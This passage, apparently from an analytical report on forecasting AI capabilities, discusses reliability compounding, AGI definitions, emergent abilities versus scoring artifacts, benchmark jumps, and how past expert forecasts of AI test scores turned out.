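| 90% | 12% | 7 | 120 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 | 125 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 | 129 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 | 130 |

Rising from IQ 80 to 100 makes no practical difference on the 20-step task, because the system fails almost every time at both levels. Rising 4 points from 125 to 129 takes it from usually failing to usually succeeding. The next point, from 129 to 130, lets it manage tasks ten times as long, because its error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

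If the norm group is instead skilled workers who average 97 per cent with an SD of 1 point, the same rise from 95 to 99 per cent is a gain of 60 IQ points rather than 4. We need to know the task to tell whether that gain is useful.

Real tasks are less strict than this formula. If a checker catches and repairs half of the errors, 95 per cent reliability works like 97.5, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 36 to 60 per cent. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. METR's time horizon allows a rough test of this, because METR calculates it for more than one success rate. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be 3.9 hours. It was actually at most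 1.5, so models seem to fail less often on long tasks, and more often on short ones, than simple compounding implies. Some short tasks are probably just hard for them.

The gap also shows how much the required reliability affects a forecast. From 1.5 hours to 12 is three doublings, which take a year if the horizon doubles every four months. A user who can live with failure half the time could therefore hand over a task of a given length about a year before a user who needs 80 per cent. (In May, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80 per cent success, so this threshold is moving quickly too.)

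Gains at low reliability can be valuable when people can check an answer with little effort and try again. Suppose a program looks for a mathematical proof and a computer can verify each attempt. With ten independent attempts, raising each attempt's success rate from 5 to 20 per cent raises the chance of at least one valid proof from 40 to 89 per cent. The useful threshold for this job is near the bottom of the scale, rather than near the top as it is for an unsupervised 20-step job.

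Morris and colleagues try to link their levels to uses. They expect Competent AGI to be suitable as an equal partner on a task, and Expert AGI to be able to take the lead while a person gives guidance. They also expect job losses at the Expert level as machines become able to replace people in more industries. This ordering is reasonable, but they offer no measurements to show that anything special happens at the 90th percentile. Their example of the image generator DALL-E 2 suggests that users' skill matters too. They rate its pictures at the Expert level, but think the system may only be Competent in practice because most users can't write good enough prompts.

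The cost limit in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition has a similar problem. An employer has little reason to replace a worker with a system that does the job slightly better at five times the price, unless speed is very valuable. So a system could meet the definition well before it was worth using. A system that failed in a handful of occupations could also replace many workers without meeting the definition.

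### When several conditions must hold

If a target has several conditions and a system keeps each ability once it has gained it, the target date is the latest of the separate dates:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ)

Fast progress on the other conditions can't bring this date forward. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a good example because an overall score of 100 per cent requires full marks on all ten abilities. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The last column gives the date when a straight line through each pair of scores reaches full marks.

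| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | August 2026 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | March 2027 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | January 2028 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | March 2029 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | October 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | never |
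| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | never |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | never |
| Total (maximum 100) | 27 | 57 | January 2029 |

On the trend line, the total reaches 100 in January 2029, but three of its parts didn't improve and another wouldn't reach full marks until 2032. A third of the 30-point gain came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks, so later models can't gain more there. The 2029 date therefore depends on the lagging abilities improving fast enough to keep the total rising at the same pace.

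Two scores are far too few to support a forecast, so neither "never" nor "October 2032" is a reliable prediction. The score for long-term storage, the ability to keep learning new things, could rise quickly if developers found a good way to give models a lasting memory. The date would then depend on when they found it, and the mathematics scores contain almost no information about that.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, also concludes that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested don't meet this one, because their abilities are uneven and the definition requires parity with people across the whole profile. The first system to meet it will therefore be far above people in many respects. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes this point about AGI at the level of the median human, since current models are already superhuman at many tasks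 and weak at others.

The Metaculus question shows how hard it is to predict which condition will be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rated the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three conditions as met, the Turing test by GPT-4.5, Winograd by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Only the Atari condition remained, possibly because language model companies have little to gain from beating a game that specialised programs had beaten years earlier.

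Mollick's count is generous. It uses three different models, released over about five years, while Metaculus requires a single system that can also explain its SAT answers and report its progress in the game. It also leaves open whether GPT-4 had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Even so, a forecaster who knew that GPT-3 had met one condition in 2020 could not have used that to work out when a model would meet the fourth.

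Forecasters can make a similar mistake with probabilities. If each of four conditions has a 50 per cent chance of being met by 2028, the chance that all four are met is 6 per cent if they are independent and 50 per cent if they are always met together. The conditions in AGI definitions fall between these two cases, because one better model often improves several abilities at once. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how the conditions are related as well as when each will be met.

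### After the crossing

When GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, it showed that a model could answer a set of legal questions to the standard states accept from people, but not that it could do a lawyer's job. Writing for the University of Sydney, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that the same mark is more informative for a student, because the understanding she needs to pass also helps her at work. Employers can therefore use her result to predict how she will do. A model can answer correctly without being able to counsel a nervous client or judge an ambiguous case. Riemer and Peter base their argument on the nature of the test and offer no data on how models perform in law firms. Martínez's check offers some support, since GPT-4 did much worse on the essays, which are closer to legal work, than on the exam as a whole.

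The Olympiad threshold has a better record as a forecast. By mid-August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the twelve prominent predictions it tracks. The only correct prediction was gold at the IMO in 2025, which Google's Gemini Deep Think reached. Two of the four wrong ones were about work in the same year. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code.

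So AI won the medal by the predicted date, but by the site's assessment the predicted changes at work didn't happen on time. This is decent evidence that a contest result is a poor guide to when work will be automated, though five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a small and unrepresentative sample. The comparison also favors the Olympiad, because an exam score is easier to verify than whether agents have "joined the workforce". And we can't infer from a missed deadline in 2025 how late the change will be. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their AGI score doesn't directly predict automation.

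People who like thresholds can answer that they are meant to test the forecaster, and that they do this well even when the machine's success means little. The essay *hurtling through 2026* (2026) sets two thresholds in each of five areas, including mathematics and video games. The easier one is given about an 80 per cent chance of being met by the end of the year, and the harder one about a 20 per cent chance. A forecaster who judges such odds well should expect four of the five easier thresholds to be met, and one of the five harder ones. The test is weak with so few forecasts, though vague predictions would allow no test at all. If the forecasts are independent, even a perfect judge of odds would see two or fewer of the easier thresholds met about 6 per cent of the time.

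The usual complaint about public thresholds is that developers train models to reach them. Riemer and Peter make this complaint about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that leading models had failed. The best score rose from 8 per cent for o1 in early 2025 to 38.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview about a year later. They attribute the rise to models getting better at the kind of question in the exam. That may well explain part of the increase, but a generally more capable model would also score higher, and the scores alone can't show how much each contributed. Testing models on fresh questions of the same difficulty could separate the two. Burnell and Kelly (2026) of Google DeepMind therefore propose, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, keeping the test questions private.

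People also change thresholds after proposing them. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", and in a small example of this, Metaculus renamed the target of its question from AGI to "weakly general AI". Such changes needn't be dishonest. When machines pass a test but still can't do what people expected to come with it, it's sensible to conclude that it was the wrong test. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding new tasks, so that a system can't earn its level by mastering a fixed list. This makes the level more meaningful but harder to forecast, because the tasks that will decide the result may not exist yet.

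A fixed threshold can also become impossible to check if its test is no longer given. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) collected forecasts for the same medal that the AGI question uses as a standard, and the median was July 2031. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous", probably because the contest was no longer running.

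## What makes scores jump

When the frontier score jumps, a forecaster needs to know whether the models changed or only the testing did. If a company has found a better way to train models, its next model will probably keep the gain, but if testers have only changed the scoring, a model scored the old way will fit the old trend again.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Researchers first debated jumps by model size rather than date. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose well above it. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until their training reached about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, models trained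 with around 10²² operations scored no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extending the scores of smaller models. One of their cases shows that a flat trend may not last. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design was the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later beat chance with about eight times the training compute.

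A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced most of these jumps. They assumed that a model's error on each token (a digit, a word or part of a word) falls smoothly as the model grows. With N parameters, the chance of getting one token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c and α are constants and α is negative. An exact-match test gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right, so the score is roughly p^L. If p rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the model gets an average of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 digits right in a five-digit answer. It gets the whole answer right 3, 17 and 59 per cent of the time.

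"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of GPT-3 family models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact match, which gives credit only when every digit is right, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. Counting the wrong digits in the same answers showed smooth improvement instead. Adding more test questions also showed that even the small models performed above chance.

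Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, only 4 produced any of the jumps that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand, and exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for over 92 per cent of those jumps. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. If nine in ten did, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics didn't cause the jumps. The re-scoring of LaMDA is more convincing. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave the right option. They also produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps, just by picking a sharp enough metric.

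Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this fully refuted the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, models assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this doesn't explain when scores will jump, and that many jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right.

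A forecaster can test for this cause by scoring the same answers with partial credit. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the wording of the prompt, removing worked examples from it, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the rise in scores. A jump that passes all these checks is more likely to come from a change in the model.

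Partial credit can also give early warning of a jump. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project to choose between 25 training datasets. The probabilities that small models gave to right answers made results on five benchmarks over 80 per cent predictable, and the small models needed only 0.01 per cent of the computing power of the full-sized ones. But choosing between datasets is easier than predicting when a score will jump, and outsiders rarely have the necessary data. TrackingAI's IQ scores, for example, are based on counts of right answers, which can't show that a model has gone from nearly ruling out the right shape to nearly choosing it.

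### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Later studies found some jumps under smooth metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 datasets. They compared the scores with training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in two languages, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is about 11 per cent.

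Du and colleagues still found the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they measured the probability of the right option instead of accuracy. The Brier score results are less clear, because that score was already improving before the threshold. Scores climbed gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below 2.2. Even a gradual climb can ruin a forecast, because a straight line through scores of 25, 25 and 25 per cent on a four-option test stays at 25, even if the next model will score higher. The value 2.2 holds for one mix of training text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so a forecaster can't apply it to GPT or Claude.

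Scores also depend partly on luck in training. A company usually trains a large model once, starting from random values for its parameters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of different starting values and tested them on additions longer than any in training. At many sizes, some models could do the task and others couldn't, with few in between. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average rose fairly smoothly because the share of successful runs was growing.

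Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They randomly reset its last layers and trained it on different mixes of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mix. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, nearly every run scored close to zero because the model didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some runs stayed near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every run scored around 25 per cent or higher. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so a harsh scoring rule didn't cause it.

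Suppose the chance that one training run acquires some skill rises from 10 to 30 to 50 per cent over three generations of models. A single company has a 37 per cent chance of acquiring it by the second generation. If five companies each train one model per generation, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one has it by then is 90 per cent. Competition therefore makes a jump in the frontier score come earlier and its date easier to predict, though no single company's date becomes more certain.

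The evidence comes mostly from small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the others reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives a reason not to expect such jumps everywhere. During training, models switched abruptly between ways of answering a specially built set of tests, even under smooth metrics, but their performance on ten common datasets was stable.

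### One missing skill

Most benchmarks average over many questions, and the average should rise smoothly if models learn to solve them one at a time. It jumps only if a model starts solving many questions at once, which happens when they all depend on a skill it has just gained. Following the answer format in the Qwen experiment is a simple example, because a model that can't produce a valid answer fails both history and chemistry questions.

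*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces some sudden gains to changes in attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a language model uses to predict the next one. The study used Pythia, a family of small models whose makers saved copies throughout training, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random start. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it assigned to the right answer stayed very low for thousands of training steps, then shot up between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, some attention heads began drawing on the earlier occurrence of the sequence.

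To check that the heads caused the gain, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and put them into the copy just before it. The earlier copy then recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the model was already good enough and the attention patterns were the bottleneck. Larger models acquired these patterns earlier on average. The experiment shows that a bottleneck can cause a jump, but not how often one does in a frontier model, because the largest model tested had 410 million parameters and the tasks required one token each.

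Learning one missing skill could raise a model's IQ score a lot, but later models can't repeat that gain. If ten of Mensa Norway's 35 puzzles involve rotating a shape, a model that learns to handle rotation gains up to 30 IQ points, because TrackingAI counts each puzzle as 3 points.

Results for individual questions can show whether a jump came from one new skill or a general improvement. Suppose a model failed 20 puzzles, 8 of which involve rotation, and its successor solves 6 of the 20. If all 6 involve rotation, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 1,400. If the 6 are a mixture, a general improvement is more likely. Most rankings publish only the total score, so readers can't check this.

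### A new way of training

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. It got 25 questions right on Mensa Norway's IQ test and scored 120, while The Deep Dive noted that other models had made little progress since earlier that year. o1 also kept its lead on questions that Maxim Lott had never put online, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

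The size of the rise depends on which earlier model is the baseline. ChatGPT-4 scored 85 in March 2024, so the gain between the two OpenAI models was 35 points. But Lott reported that same month that Anthropic's Claude 3 scored 101, so the frontier score rose by only 19 points in six months. At Sam Altman's rate of 15 points a year, 7 or 8 of those points were expected. The other 11 or 12 correspond to four puzzles, a difference that chance could explain, since each score has an error of 8 points. The IQ scores alone are therefore weak evidence of a jump.

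The Epoch Capabilities Index gives better evidence because it combines many tests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129.1 in August 2024 and o1-preview scored 135.8 five weeks later, a gain of 6.7 points. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow something close to a controlled comparison, because the reasoning model R1 was built on the ordinary model V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later, a gain of 6.6 points. Google's "Thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, from January 2025, scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary Flash model, though the 90 per cent interval for the ordinary model is 13 points wide.

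ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles that are easy for people, shows a much larger jump. These are results that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has published for the original version and for a harder one introduced in March 2025:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | about 20% | – |
| o3, preview version | December 2024 | 76% | – |
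| o3, as released | April 2025 | 53% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 67% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% | 77% |

Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI had barely moved before this, with GPT-3 at 0 per cent in 2020. Part of the later leap comes from how steeply scores on the test rise with ability. On Epoch's curve for ARC-AGI, a model at GPT-4o's level on the index should solve about 3 per cent of the puzzles, and one at the level of the released o3, 18 index points higher, should solve nearly 60 per cent.

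ARC-AGI-2 is an even clearer example. Between Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score rose 61 percentage points in just over seven months, which would have looked like a breakthrough to anyone watching only that test. Over the same period the index, which tracks general progress, rose 7.7 points, slightly less than its usual pace.

A new method should raise scores on many tests at once, and other companies should reproduce the gain within months. Both happened with reasoning models. These models also needed more computation per answer, which OpenAI's customers could see in the price and the waiting time.

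### The same model under two setups

The preview of o3 scored 76 per cent under one limit on computation, and the same model scored 88 per cent when OpenAI let it use about 170 times as much.

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published results showing a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This version replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to work out. The model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

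The foundation treats the standard score as the like-for-like figure, and by that measure progress was still very fast. The best score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent six weeks later. If a forecaster plots the 99.9 per cent after Opus 5's score, the latest rise appears to be 70 points, but 37 of those points come from the change of harness.

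Both scores are valid, and a customer who gets OpenAI's features with the model may care more about the 99.9. But a trend requires testing every model with the same setup, or testing at least one older model with both setups. If Opus 5 also gained 37 points with better memory management, much of its earlier failure would have been due to the harness. If it gained only 2, Astra would be unusually good at using the extra features.

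### Long gaps between releases

Steady progress comes out in steps because companies release models one at a time. At 14 index points a year, a new record after 53 days should be about 2 points higher than the last one, and a record after seven months should be about 8 points higher. An 8-point rise is a jump in the first case and ordinary progress in the second. The comparison that matters is

surplus = rise in score − (earlier slope × time since the last record)

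Gaps in model size can mislead in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next one down. A smooth rise across that range looks like a sudden jump if nobody has tested a model in between. They also blame short tests. A model that gets 1 per cent of sums right will score zero on a 100-question test 37 per cent of the time, so it may appear to have no ability.

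In Epoch AI's data, which start in January 2023, the best model before GPT-4 is Meta's LLaMA-65B, at 109.7. GPT-4 came out 18 days later and scored 126.2. Part of the gap comes from missing earlier models, since a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 113.0 and the GPT-3.5 line was older than LLaMA. Secrecy also widened the gap, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. At 6 points a year, the pace Epoch AI finds for non-reasoning models, that delay accounts for 3 or 4 of the 13 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of GPT-4's lead was therefore probably real.

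A trend line that started just before GPT-4's release would have risen very fast, unlike the nearly flat one that starts with GPT-4 itself.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

A jump raises the score once, while an acceleration raises the slope of the trend, which matters far more to a forecast several years ahead. Epoch AI finds that record-setting models since o1-mini have gained 14 points a year, 2.3 times the pace of non-reasoning models. Its analysis follows an April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which found a break in the trend when reasoning models arrived.

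Gregory Lewis, whose objections to Epoch's index came up earlier, thinks a change in the tests could explain at least part of this. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the same skills companies were training reasoning models in. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, or about twice as sharply if he removes a constraint that pulls the estimated slopes together.

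A simple example shows how new tests could produce an acceleration. Imagine that models gain 2 points a year in knowledge and 10 in reasoning, and that neither rate ever changes. If the old tests depend 80 per cent on knowledge and 20 per cent on reasoning, measured progress is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points a year

If the new tests reverse the weights, it becomes

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 points a year

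The measured pace has risen 2.3-fold, as in Epoch's comparison, with no acceleration in either ability.

METR's time horizons seemed to confirm the acceleration independently, but Lewis argues that the two measures may share the same distortion. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs. Models began to improve faster around the point when they had finished the short ones. Errors compound over a long job, so a small gain in reliability raises scores more on long tasks than on short ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, which fits Lewis's explanation. He describes his evidence as far from conclusive.

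In Epoch's table, the best non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. They gained 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning at length can't have directly caused this, because these models didn't do it. Lewis's explanation would still apply if they too were getting better at mathematics and programming. But companies may also have found better training data, including text written by reasoning models, and GPT-4's unusually high score makes the first period look slow.

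Several checks could help distinguish a real acceleration from a change in the tests. The most direct is to give models from 2022 to 2026 one fixed set of questions, with enough easy and hard ones that no model scores near zero or 100 per cent. A real, general acceleration should appear in those scores too. Epoch could also recalculate the index using only benchmarks published before 2024, although the best models may already score too close to the maximum on those. Another check is to compare pairs such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on old and new benchmarks separately. If R1 is ahead only in mathematics and programming, the acceleration is real for those subjects but the index exaggerates it for everything else.

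Progress on reasoning-heavy tasks has probably accelerated somewhat. R1 came out within a month of V3 and beat it by a wide margin, and the mix of tests can't have changed much in that time. It is much less certain that AI in general has been improving more than twice as fast since 2024.

### How common jumps are

The largest collection of jumps outside AI comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace describes its search through nearly forty technological trends, such as the size of ships, the power of explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

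size in years = (new value − value expected from the trend) / earlier slope

It found ten events that clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at once. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a ceramic that became a superconductor at far higher temperatures than earlier materials. It also found dozens of smaller or less certain jumps. So large jumps happen, but most technological progress occurs without them.

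These numbers don't convert easily into a probability for AI. AI Impacts looked partly for trends that people suspected of containing a jump, so its sample probably overstates how common jumps are. IQ scores and benchmark percentages also lack the natural units that explosive power and message speed have. And a century of progress is too large a unit for measuring jumps in a field this fast. At 14 points a year, it would be 1,400 points on Epoch's index, but a jump of ten points can make a two-year forecast badly wrong.

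Measuring a jump in years also makes its size depend on the trend used for comparison. When o1-mini reached 136.6 in September 2024, it was about 7.4 points above the line through the five previous records, or more than three years of progress at that line's slow rate. It was 4 points, or about eight months, ahead of Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models, which also uses later results, up to February 2025.

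Epoch's table allows a small count of jumps in AI itself. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose 17 times. If the expected gain is 6 points a year before o1-mini and 14 after it, only o1-mini's rise exceeds the expected gain by more than 3 points, with a surplus of about 5. The next largest surplus is o1's, at 2.3 points, or two months of progress. The index averages many tests, so it jumps less often than single tests do. One jump in 17 is very little data. If each new record had the same independent chance of being a jump, the 95 per cent interval for that chance would run from about 0.2 to 29 per cent.

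## How forecasts of AI test scores have turned out

Since 2018, several contests and panels have asked people to predict AI test scores, and enough results are in to judge their accuracy. Forecasters can extend a trend line, but they can also allow for things it leaves out, such as rumours about unreleased models or a company's decision to work on mathematics.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice options, and another was the general-knowledge test MMLU. The other two tested whether programs could recognise actions in videos, and objects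 in images that someone had altered to fool them. These were the forecasts and results for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecasters' 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | result above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | result above it |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | result inside |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | result inside |

When the contest began, the record on MATH was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected it to rise by 5.8 percentage points, to 12.7 per cent, by June 2022. It rose by 43.4 points, to 50.3 per cent, which was 7.5 times the expected gain. On a logistic scale like the one behind Epoch's index, the gain was only about four times what they expected. They had forecast 52 per cent for June 2025, and AI came within two points of that three years early.

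The 50.3 per cent came from Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published the result on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the result would have counted towards 2023, and the forecasters would have looked much more accurate without knowing any more about AI.

The contest's design may explain some of the forecasters' error. The prize money averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter. One participant suspected that showing the current score pulled less-informed forecasters down towards it. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no limit on its width, and it gave only about a one in four chance of a score higher than Minerva's in 2026.

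In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June. He later graded all the forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH record reached 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters forecast MATH reasonably well but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two models that existed at the time would already have given 74.2 per cent.

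The rules also affected the outcome. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3 per cent on MATH with a tool that let it run its own programs. A reader asked whether this should count and was told that the questions assumed no calculator, though the Metaculus version may not have included that condition. The condition changes the score by almost 15 points, nearly as much as the gain in the year before.

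### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with a broader group of forecasters, made up of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The superforecasters were generalists with strong records on earlier questions, mostly in geopolitics. According to Hadshar, participants worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and explained their reasoning in writing, with prizes for good explanations.

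By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of the four main AI questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
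| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the Olympiad surprised them most. An event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 such cases. One miss therefore doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck.

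Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

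### Panels in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts were much more accurate in a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Around the start of 2025, the survey asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. Participants could also add an 80 per cent interval, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

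| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

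The second starting scores are from OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while people were still answering.

Two of the median forecasts were almost exact, though the one for FrontierMath was close partly by luck. The 24 per cent was OpenAI's own measurement, while the final score was Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was only 18.7 per cent. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July, so forecasters were predicting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist yet. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks. Jaš made the same mistake when his line went above the maximum score on the Mensa test.

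The forecasters were mostly readers of a newsletter about AI progress, and half of them expected machines to do every job better than people by 2030. Even so, they forecast combined revenue of $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Only 58 per cent of the forecasters' 80 per cent intervals for revenue contained the actual figure. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the miss, but threefold growth from the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

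The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated progress on a coding test. The institute surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

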